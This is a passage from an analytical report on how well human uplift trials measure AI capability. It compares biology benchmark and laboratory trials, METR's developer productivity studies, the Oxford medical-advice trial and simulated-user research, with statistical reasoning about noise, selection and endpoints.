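The 47 technical participants received their condition and task at random. The other ten alternated between conditions in a fixed order and picked tasks from a spreadsheet, starting with whichever benchmark had the fewest completed answers. That rule made it hard to save easy questions for one condition, but participants could predict which condition came next. Anything they learned about biology from a model could also help them on later control questions, which would make the measured uplift too small.

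Participants' expectations could bias the results in the opposite direction. Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, and after control tasks Zhang and colleagues asked them which obstacles a model might have helped them overcome. They earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, and could stop after half an hour without progress. Someone who expected to have a model on the next question had little reason to persist with a hard one on their own. The lack of a bonus also removed a motive to cheat, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so the pay scheme may have reduced one bias and increased another.

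Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 about halfway through data collection, and the team added it to the trial. Only 11% of participants, perhaps six people, used it, so it is not surprising that the team found no significant effect on results. Even before this addition, the mixture of models made it impossible to link the result to one model's benchmark score, as at Active Site.

### When the screen and the trial share questions

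Unlike the planning and laboratory trials, this one used the screen's questions as its endpoint. An assisted participant could paste a question into a model and submit its answer, and about 80% of the assisted cases included at least one direct request for an answer. If all assisted participants only copied the model's answers, the trial would reproduce the model's benchmark score with extra noise. The trial and the benchmark would then almost certainly agree, even if the questions had little to do with laboratory work.

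To see how large the effect could be, suppose half of the variation in benchmark scores across a set of models reflects real-world usefulness, 30% reflects skill with this style of question, 10% comes from the particular questions chosen and 10% is noise. Suppose also that trial scores have the same mixture, but with noise that is independent of the benchmark's.

| Benchmark score compared with | Correlation |
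|---|---|
| A trial using the same questions | 0.90 |
| A trial using different questions from the same benchmark | 0.80 |
| Real-world usefulness | 0.71 |

Using different questions for the screen and the trial would therefore only partly solve the problem, because both would still reward skill at the same kind of question. Someone who treated the first correlation as evidence of validity would greatly overestimate the benchmark.

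Zhang and colleagues don't present their trial as a validation of the benchmarks. It measures how much of a model's ability reaches the person using it, which a screen can't do, and on the MBCT that was only about half. But readers could mistake the trial for independent confirmation that high benchmark scores mean dangerous uplift. SecureBio is linked to the VCT, and several people on the study helped create ABC-Bench.

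### 4.16 against 1.42

Active Site ran its eight-week laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was new, and its participants used many of the same models as those in the Scale AI and SecureBio trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* estimates a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The Scale AI and SecureBio estimate is an odds ratio, so its interval, which starts at 2.63, can't be compared directly with Active Site's. Converted to a risk ratio, that estimate is about 3.5, and the two intervals overlap slightly.

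Base rates explain little of the gap. When 78% of the control arm completes a task, as with Active Site's warm-up, the risk ratio can't exceed 1.28, which pulls the laboratory average down. Odds ratios have no such ceiling, yet those for Active Site's five tasks average only 1.4, with a range of about 0.8 to 1.8.

Chance is an unlikely explanation too. The ratio of 3.5 is about 2.5 times the ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.2. If the true effects were equal, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time, assuming both published intervals are wide enough. That figure rises to 8% if the benchmark trial's standard error should be doubled to account for repeated answers from the same ten people.

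The participants also differed. Active Site recruited mostly science and engineering undergraduates, while most of the benchmark questions went to people from the humanities, who may have had more to gain. Some had also worked in testing language models. Hong and colleagues looked for such patterns in cell culture. For each additional standard deviation of biology experience, the odds ratio for having a model was 0.68 times as large, so people with less experience seemed to gain more. At that rate, participants would need almost three standard deviations less experience to turn an odds ratio of 1.4 into 4.16. Active Site's participants averaged about 5 on a 30-point experience scale, with a standard deviation of nearly 5, so a complete beginner would be only one standard deviation below them. The estimate is noisy, though, and at the lower end of its interval (0.34), one standard deviation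 would explain nearly the whole gap. People with more experience of language models also seemed to gain less, which would make the gap harder to explain, but that result is uncertain too.

The endpoint is therefore the most likely main cause. Both arms of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the assisted participants became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the control arm became more convinced that models would have helped. Videos of someone handling cells may teach skills that written answers can't. Active Site compares the gap to the difference between memorising a driver's manual and driving.

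*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two trials, argues that AI is removing the cognitive obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. It recommends testing novices who design an experiment with AI and leave the bench work to trained staff or an automated laboratory. That trial would be valuable, but the unworkable cloning plans at Active Site show that cognitive obstacles remained. Zhang and colleagues gave participants a complete, expertly written question and often a list of possible answers, whereas Active Site gave its participants a goal. The important difference may be whether participants have to work out what to ask, and a design trial would miss this if experts wrote the questions.

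Measured uplift depends heavily on the endpoint, even within one study. In the benchmark trial, the ratio of assisted to control scores is 5.4 on the VCT and 0.9 on Long-Form Virology. That range is wider than the headline figure's confidence interval, which doesn't account for the choice of endpoint.

The two trials allow a very rough estimate of how much that choice adds. After subtracting sampling error, the gap between their risk ratios implies that changing the endpoint, along with the participants and setting, typically raises or lowers a trial's result by a factor of about 1.8. The benchmark trial's sampling error is a factor of about 1.2. With both sources of error included, its result would typically be off by a factor of 1.84 as an estimate of uplift on some other biological task. Four times as many independent participants would reduce that to 1.79.

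## METR's trials: differences between participants and who agrees to take part

The ten main participants in the Scale AI and SecureBio trial alternated between working with and without a model, so Zhang and colleagues could compare each person with themselves. METR has taken this idea further in its trials of software developers. The developers' work is harmless, but the trials show how much a good design can reduce the noise from differences in skill, and what happens when the people who rely most on AI refuse to take part.

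### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which is now mainly of historical interest as a measurement of AI. Sixteen experienced developers listed bugs to fix and features to add in open-source projects they already worked on. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

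Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, which implies a p-value of about 0.03. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the rest of the equation fails to predict. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. The forecasts matter because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly bigger, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106. Without any adjustment, the slowdown would have been 34%.

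### Person, task and residual

Times vary because some developers are faster than others and some tasks are bigger than others. There is also a residual, which covers everything else, such as a bad night's sleep. If the three are independent, their variances add up:

Variance of log T = person + task + residual

Becker and colleagues don't publish this split, but it can be roughly reconstructed from their figures. The published interval implies a standard error of 0.079 for β. With 136 tasks in one arm and 110 in the other, the variance left after adjusting for the forecasts is about 0.38. The forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. If the correlation is similar for the logarithms, the forecasts account for 36% of the variance, and the total variance is about 0.59.

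| Source of variation | Variance of log time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Task size and developer's speed, as far as the forecasts predict them | 0.21 | 36% |
| Other lasting differences between developers | Close to 0 | – |
| Unforeseen difficulty of the task, and residual | 0.38 | 64% |

The first row combines differences between developers with differences between tasks, because developers who know they are slow forecast longer times. The second row is close to zero because a separate term for each developer explained very little once the forecasts were in the equation. Nobody did the same task twice, so the data can't separate an unexpectedly hard task from a developer's bad day. Without the forecasts in the equation, an effect of 19% would have had an interval from about −2% to +44% and would not have been statistically significant.

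Suppose METR had instead given half the developers AI for all their tasks and the other half none. One unusually fast developer would then have lowered the average of a whole arm. To match the standard error of the actual trial, this version would need about

N = 16 × (1 + m × s² / v)

people, where m is the number of tasks per person (about 15), v is the leftover variance of 0.38, and s is the standard deviation of the developers' log speeds after any adjustment for forecasts.

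| Typical difference in speed between developers | People needed if each works only with or only without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Factor of 1.1 | 22 |
| Factor of 1.25 | 47 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 120 |
| Factor of 2 | 320 |

Good forecasts therefore accounted for much of the precision in METR's trial, and comparing people with themselves may not have greatly reduced the number of participants needed. That comparison might help more in most other uplift trials, which have no such forecasts and whose participants can easily differ by a factor of two. But many of them couldn't use METR's design. For example, a novice at Active Site who had learned cell culture with a model's help would still have had that skill when trying again without one.

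### What 16 people can represent

The standard error of 0.079 is enough to judge the effect on these 16 developers. Estimating the effect on developers in general is harder, because AI may help some developers more than others. If the true effects on log time had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error would rise to √(0.2²/16 + 0.079²), or 0.094, and the interval would run from −1% to +43%. As with the ten people who answered biology questions, more tasks per person would not help much. With 1,000 tasks each, the standard error would still be about 0.05.

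The effects may have varied less than that. Becker and colleagues got similar intervals when they allowed for correlation between tasks by the same developer, and a somewhat wider one when they also resampled the developers. They estimate that 75% of the developers were slower with AI and conclude that some of the others gained from it. But with about 15 tasks per developer, each developer's estimated effect has a standard error of roughly 0.32. If AI had slowed everyone by 19%, chance alone would have made about five of the 16 look faster, and only four did.

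Another result depended on the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. This suggested that skill with the tool takes a long time to develop. After publication, a second developer reported having misstated their experience, which was actually over 100 hours. That developer had been slower with AI, and including their tasks moved the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

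The 16 developers were also unusual. On average they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues found some evidence that AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best. The result may therefore not apply to someone starting a new project, and a standard error doesn't account for this.

### Developers who would not work without AI

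In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. It cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Six months later, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) called the data an unreliable signal of how AI was affecting productivity. The estimates from METR (2026) are:

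| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Combining the two groups in the second trial, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives a time saving of about 6%, with an interval from a 17% saving to a 5% loss. Neither group's result is significant. The evidence of a change since the first trial is stronger. The ratio of time with AI to time without it fell from 1.19 in the first trial to 0.82 among returning developers in the second, a drop with a p-value of about 0.02 if the two estimates are independent. But the first ratio covers all 16 original developers, while the second covers only the ten who were willing to come back.

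More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the time AI saves.

The coin flip doesn't protect against this, because it only makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on three-quarters of all tasks and 50% on the rest. The average saving on the log scale is 19%. If developers hold back every task in the second group, the trial measures 5%. With the precision of METR's second trial, the interval would run from a 15% saving to a 6% loss. With 100 times as many tasks, it would narrow to a saving of 4% to 6%, still far from 19%.

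Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This kind of selection is more serious because it happens after tasks are randomly assigned, so even the submitted tasks may not be comparable between the two groups. If developers abandon the hardest tasks assigned to be done without AI, the remaining ones take less time and AI looks less useful. But METR thought this was a smaller problem than the developers and tasks missing from the trial altogether.

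By late 2025 many developers were also running several AI agents at once, or doing something else while an agent worked, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Someone who completes two tasks side by side in an hour and records an hour for each has recorded twice the time they spent. Averaging more records would not remove this error if most people made it in the same direction.

METR attributes the refusals mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI but thinks the pay cut contributed. Both changed between the trials, so the data can't separate their effects. If tasks took about as long as before, the lower rate paid for more than three times as many tasks for roughly the same total wages. That would have been a good way to reduce noise, but the lower rate probably made the selection worse. METR considered several remedies, including shorter, more intensive trials with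 higher pay, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. The second would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but it would probably put off even more of the people who rely on AI, and it would bring back the differences between people that the original design removed.

This bias is especially bad for checking a capability screen because it probably grows as models improve, so unlike a constant bias, it can change how the models rank. If a better model makes people less willing to work without it, the trial underestimates that model's benefit by more. A model with a true saving of 40% could then have the same measured saving as one with a true saving of 20%, and a screen that correctly scored it higher would seem to be wrong.

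Some developers also chose different kinds of task when they had AI agents, a problem that better recruitment would not solve. Saving ten hours on a task nobody would otherwise have done is worth less than saving ten hours on ordinary work. METR (2026) tried to address this in a May survey by asking separately about speed and about the value of what people produced. But surveys are a weak substitute for a trial, given how wrong developers in the first trial were about their own speed.

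### Fable 5 against Opus 4.6

One of the alternatives METR had proposed in February was to give everyone the same task. In November 2026 it piloted a version of this, comparing two AI models instead of comparing AI with no AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes the trial. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing AI model, and METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 (8 divided by 4.4).

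This design avoids most of the problems that spoiled the second developer trial. Nobody has to give up AI, so people who depend on it have less reason to stay away, although some may still dislike being given the older model. Participants also can't hold back tasks. The outcome is how fast a script runs, which a computer can measure, and participants don't have to divide their day among several tasks. The time limit covers only active human time, so work that a model does while its user is away doesn't count toward it, which makes sense if the researcher's time is the scarce resource.

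Giving everyone the same task also removes differences in task size, which were a large source of variation in the developer trials. But someone who has already sped up a script can't start afresh with the other model, so each participant works with only one, and differences between people again add their full variation to the comparison.

A trial with two tasks of similar difficulty could solve this by having each person do one task with each model, in random order. If the same person's results on the two tasks have a correlation of ρ, this needs only (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a trial in which each person does one task. With a correlation of 0.5, that is a quarter as many people and half as many working hours. (A later section gives the sample sizes needed to separate two models.)

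Stating the result as a speed-up makes it easy to understand but can magnify noise. The 4.4-hour figure is the time the Fable 5 group took to reach the Opus 4.6 group's final level. If the Fable 5 group was improving by 5 points an hour at that time on some performance scale, an error of 2 points in the Opus 4.6 group's final level would shift the time by 24 minutes either way, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.0. If progress had slowed to 2 points an hour, the same error would shift the time by an hour, and the range would be 1.5 to 2.4. The slower rate is quite possible, because people usually find the easy improvements first.

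Using one task also leaves out the uncertainty from how much the speed-up varies between tasks, which adding participants cannot reduce. Fable 5 may be unusually good at this kind of optimisation, or Opus 4.6 unusually bad. If the speed-up typically varies between research tasks by a factor of 1.5, a perfectly measured 1.8 on one task is compatible with a typical speed-up anywhere from 0.8 to 4.0. A perfectly measured average of 1.8 over ten tasks would narrow this to between 1.4 and 2.3. The task METR chose also has a clear goal and immediate feedback. Much research has neither, and the developers in the 2025 trial complained that AI missed unwritten requirements in their projects.

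The pilot had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model helps compared with working unaided. A developer would need that number to judge whether a model crosses a danger threshold. But the difference between the models is enough to check whether a screen ranks them correctly. If later trials kept Opus 4.6 as the common reference and reused the task, they could place each new model on the same scale without requiring anyone to work unaided.

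### Beside the models' own scores

The two models' scores when working alone differ in the same direction as in the pilot. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems freelance projects and counts how often people judge the result at least as good as a human professional's, so it isn't a fully automated screen. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects and Opus 4.6 on 4.17%. Some of the gap may come from improvements the testers made to the software around the models before they ran Fable 5.

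The score rose by a factor of 3.8 and people's speed by a factor of 1.8, but there is no reason to expect these factors to match. A project counts toward the score only if it passes a quality bar, so a modest improvement can multiply the score if many projects were just below the bar. The two measures agree on which model is better, but with only two models this is weak evidence for the index. A coin flip would agree half the time, and a screen that always gave newer models higher scores would have agreed too.

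Differences in skill also affect some automated scores directly. METR's time horizon for a model is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide these horizons by 2.3. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because such an error shifts all the models' horizons together. The scores may therefore be better for comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 than for measuring what either can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

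A much larger study found almost no benefit from a higher-scoring model. In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 of these developers on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 who had never used Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of their proposed code changes accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3).

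Unlike METR's pilot, Hua's study compares the same people with and without Fable 5. Because it uses public records, nobody could refuse to take part because they disliked working without the model, as developers did in METR's second trial. But its endpoint, the share of changes accepted, leaves little room for improvement. About 93% of the group's changes were already accepted before Fable 5 came out, so even a perfect model could have added only about 7 points. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the developers had accepted 95% of the successful ones themselves. Hua also found that the number of accepted changes per week rose by 2.4% after other model upgrades, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. This is evidence against a large jump in output but doesn't rule out a useful gain. It also doesn't show whether people finished each piece of work sooner, which is what METR's pilot measured.

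## A medical-advice trial with about 1,300 participants

Hua's endpoint was close to its ceiling before the better coding model came out. A medical trial at the University of Oxford left far more room for improvement, because people without an AI model got fewer than half of the answers right. The trial gave a harmless task to a large sample of 1,298 members of the British public. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that three AI models alone could almost always name a condition that fitted the symptoms, but people who used the same models did so less often than people who looked things up themselves.

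Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill in everyday life, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They all agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered.

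Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or a control arm. Control participants could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly used search engines and the National Health Service website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and the team stopped collecting answers at 600 per arm.

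| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% ± 1.8 | 99.2% ± 0.7 | 90.8% ± 2.3 | – |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% ± 6.2 | 67.0% ± 6.1 | 73.2% ± 5.7 | – |
| Participant names one | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most | 47% ± 4 |
| Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
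| Model alone picks the right action | 64.7% ± 3.8 | 48.8% ± 4.0 | 55.5% ± 4.0 | – |
| Participant picks the right action | 44.2% at most | 44.2% at most | 44.2% at most | about 43% ± 4 |

The ± figures are 95% intervals. Those in the second row are published, and the others are calculated from 600 answers per arm. The control arm's 47% comes from The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. It fits the published odds ratio, in which the control arm's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the assisted arms combined (interval 1.45 to 2.13). Together, these figures imply that about 33.5% of assisted answers named a relevant condition.

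The risk ratio for having a model is therefore about 0.71, with an interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.80, so the Oxford trial shows that these models made people worse at this task. Active Site's ratio for its core laboratory tasks was similar, but its interval was too wide to show whether the models helped or hurt.

### What 325 people per arm can detect

If each participant counts as one observation, each arm has about 325 observations. With a base rate of 43%, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × √(2 × 0.43 × 0.57 / 325), or 11 percentage points. Bean and colleagues instead treat the 600 answers in each arm as independent, which gives 8 points. The true figure is between the two, and is about 9 points if a person's two answers have a correlation of 0.2.

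The next table applies the same base rate to the sizes of some earlier trials.

| Trial | People per arm | Minimum detectable effect, standard deviations | Minimum detectable effect from a base rate of 43% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos pilot | 5 | 2.0 | None, even if every assisted participant succeeds |
| OpenAI 2024, one cohort | 25 | 0.8 | 38 points |
| Active Site | about 76 | 0.45 | 22 points |
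| Oxford | about 325 | 0.22 | 11 points |

The null result on choosing the right action is therefore informative. The published test statistics imply that each assisted arm scored within 2 points of the control arm, with an interval of about 6 points either way. This rules out a gain of more than about 8 points from any of the models. Participants who copied GPT-4o's answers would have gained about 22 points.

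With only 25 people per arm, the gap of about 60 points between the models alone and the people using them would still have been obvious. A trial of that size would have had only about a 16% chance of detecting the control arm's lead of 13 or 14 points in naming conditions.

More participants would not make up for having only ten scenarios. If the control arm's lead typically varies by 15 points between scenarios, the interval for its average lead over all scenarios of this kind runs from about 2 to 25 points. Recruiting thousands more people would barely narrow that interval.

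### Where the right answers went missing

Chance doesn't explain the gap, so the most likely cause is the interaction between the models and their users. The transcripts support this. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation with participants. Participants named one in their final answers only about half as often as the models did in conversation.

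The drop from 95% to 69% is partly due to missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Wording also affected the advice participants got. GPT-4o told one participant, who reported suddenly having the worst headache ever, to seek emergency care. It told another, who described a terrible headache with the same stiff neck and sensitivity to light, to rest in a dark room.

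Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) come close to isolating this last step by showing 600 people in Germany a ready-made answer from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, so that nobody had to describe symptoms. ChatGPT's advice barely changed the share of correct decisions (54.8% before and 54.2% after), while Ada's raised it from 53.2% to 64.5%. Good advice in a suitable form can therefore improve people's decisions. But the scenarios and answer options differed from those in the Oxford trial, and ChatGPT's advice may have been less accurate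 than Ada's.

Part of the 60-point gap comes from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a model that listed several possibilities had more chances to be right than a participant who listed one. The question about what to do had a single answer, and the gap there was only about 12 points on average and not statistically significant for Llama 3.

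Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. This fits the results for naming conditions, but it fits the results for choosing an action less well, since the models alone chose the wrong action 44% of the time.

### The exam questions as a screen

Bean and colleagues also checked whether MedQA, a standard benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, would have predicted the results. They selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's score on the matching questions with the accuracy of the people who used it. The model's score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing an action. In several cases, the model scored above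 80% while the people using it scored below 20%.

The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated, but this is weaker evidence against the benchmark than the difference in level. Some scenarios had very few matching questions, with six for tinnitus and ten for bleeding around the brain. A scenario's benchmark score typically has a standard error of about 10 points if the true accuracy is 80%, and the human score, based on about 60 answers, has a standard error of about 6 points. Noise of this size can hide a moderate correlation, but it is too small to explain a drop from 80% to 20%.

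Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) separate noise from real disagreement more cleanly in *ChatBench*. They took 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a common benchmark, and had people answer them by chatting with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The main study had 650 participants. Across questions, the models' accuracy alone correlated at about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using them. If noise had been the only difference, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94, so most of the disagreement was real, even though the questions were the same.

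The gap between the models also narrowed when people used them. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models answered alone, but by only 5 to 9 points with users, depending on whether the users had tried the question themselves first. Similarly, in the Oxford trial, GPT-4o alone chose the right action 16 points more often than Llama 3, but their users' results differed by at most 3 points. A screen could therefore rank the models correctly and still greatly exaggerate how much the choice between them matters. The Oxford trial can't show how well scores predict uplift across models, because three models are too few to establish a correlation.

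The format of the screen also matters. When Chang and colleagues made the models answer with a single letter, as many leaderboards do, the scores differed from the users' accuracy by 21 points on average. Letting the models answer freely cut this gap to 10 points and took almost no extra resources.

### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play the person seeking help. If simulated users behaved like real ones, developers could run something close to an uplift trial on every new model at the cost of a benchmark.

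Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, ten for each combination of scenario and model. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, about the same as the models' 56.3% average when tested alone, so on this measure the simulation predicted human performance no better than testing the models alone. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, which is somewhat closer to the real participants' 33.5% than to the models' 95%.

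The simulations also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. For each model, the team fitted a line relating human accuracy to simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that human accuracy rises by one point for every point of simulated accuracy. For choosing an action, the slopes were 0.33 ± 0.25 with GPT-4o, 0.31 ± 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 ± 0.38 with Command R+. For naming conditions, all three were slightly below zero. A slope of 0.33 has some predictive value, since it implies that people did about 33 points better on scenarios that simulated patients always got right than on those they always got wrong, but each line was fitted to only ten scenarios.

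Running more simulations of the same 30 combinations would add little information, because in 26 of them the simulated patients chose the right action either all ten times or never. The published interval of ±5.6 points was calculated as if the 300 conversations were independent. They provide little more evidence about new scenarios than 30 independent observations would, and 30 observations would give an interval of about ±18 points.

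Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found similar differences in behaviour in customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, they had 451 people do 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that normally uses simulated customers, and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and rarely objected when the AI agent made a mistake. On a 100-point index of likeness to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

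The same study suggests that simulated customers are more useful when only success rates are needed. When Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks into five bands of difficulty, success rates with GPT-4o as the customer differed from those with real people by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with 8 points between two groups of real people. GPT-4o did much worse at simulating patients in the Oxford study, so a simulator that works for flight bookings may fail for medical symptoms. Averages over a band can also hide large errors on single tasks.

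Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that even on τ-bench, an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Simulations also underestimated agents on hard tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones. A screen can't remove this error with a fixed correction, because the direction of the error changes with difficulty.

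Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a simulator on some of the real conversations in their data, which raised its correlation with human accuracy on new questions by 0.22 to 0.26. But this method requires a large human study first, and a simulator trained on how people talked to one generation of models may need new data for the next.

### Newer models and real patients

The models in the Oxford trial are now old. The team collected its data between August and October 2024 and tested no reasoning models. The Decoder points out that the team also accessed the models through developer interfaces, without the background instructions that companies give their consumer chatbots. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that current models answer health questions much better and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up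 question. More follow-up questions should help when people give incomplete descriptions, but would help less when people can't tell which of several suggestions is right.

Exam scores can't show whether the problem has gone away. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Google's Gemini now answers 97.4% of US licensing exam questions correctly, so a better model could score only slightly higher.

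The participants were also paid a flat £2.25 to pretend to be ill, which could bias the results in either direction. Someone in real pain would have more reason to keep asking questions and would know their symptoms without reading them from a page, but might also be too frightened to describe them clearly.

Most tests of newer systems have not included human participants. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) describes a scripted test of OpenAI's consumer health service, which recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test forced the system to pick a lettered option and kept it from asking questions, which is not how people use it. They tested five newer models with both that format and messages written in the style of a patient. Their criticism is reasonable, but prepared messages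 can't show what a real user would leave out or ignore.

Google has since run a much larger experiment with people preparing for a doctor's appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a three-arm trial, offered to 5,960 US adults in the Google Health App, that compared a basic chatbot with two versions of an assistant designed to guide the conversation. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and users more often felt prepared. This suggests that the design of the conversation matters as well as the model's medical knowledge. But feeling prepared is a weak proxy for making the right decision, and the trial had no arm without a chatbot.

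## How noise in trials weakens their correlation with automated scores

The Oxford trial measured its effect on naming conditions to within about 6%, and no biology trial has come close to that precision. The table compares the main trials. For ratios, it gives the standard error on the logarithmic scale, where 0.06 means an estimate is typically off by about 6% and 0.61 means it is typically off by a factor of about 1.8.

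| Trial | Sample | Unit of analysis | Endpoint | Task window | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues (RAND) | 36 people | Team (12) | Plan score, 1 to 9 | 7 weeks | −0.22 points | 0.46 points |
| OpenAI, experts | 50 people | Person | Accuracy, 1 to 10 | 5 hours | +0.88 points | About 0.42 points |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 planning trial | 8 to 10 per arm | Person | Plan score, % | 2 days | Ratio 2.53 | 0.19 or 0.29 |
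| Los Alamos, first attempt | 10 people | Person | Protein produced | About 3 days | +40 percentage points | 28 percentage points |
| Active Site, primary endpoint | 153 people | Person | Three core tasks completed | 8 weeks | Risk ratio 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Active Site, all tasks pooled | 153 people | Person and task | Success on a typical task | 8 weeks | Risk ratio 1.42 | 0.32 |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | 57 people | Answer | Benchmark accuracy | 1.5 to 13 hours | Odds ratio 4.16 | 0.24 |
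| METR, first developer trial | 16 people | Task (246) | Time taken | About 2 hours per task | Time ratio 1.19 | 0.08 |
| METR, second developer trial | 57 people | Task (over 800) | Time taken | Varied | Time ratio 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Oxford | 1,298 people | Answer | Naming a relevant condition | Up to two scenarios | Risk ratio 0.71 | 0.06 |

In the RAND and OpenAI trials, most of the noise comes from differences in skill between a few teams or a few dozen people. The Los Alamos trial had only five people per arm, and each contributed a single success or failure. In Anthropic's ratio, the main source of noise is the control arm's low and uncertain average. Active Site's trial had far more participants, but only nine succeeded. In METR's first trial, the main source of noise was tasks that turned out easier or harder than the developers had forecast.

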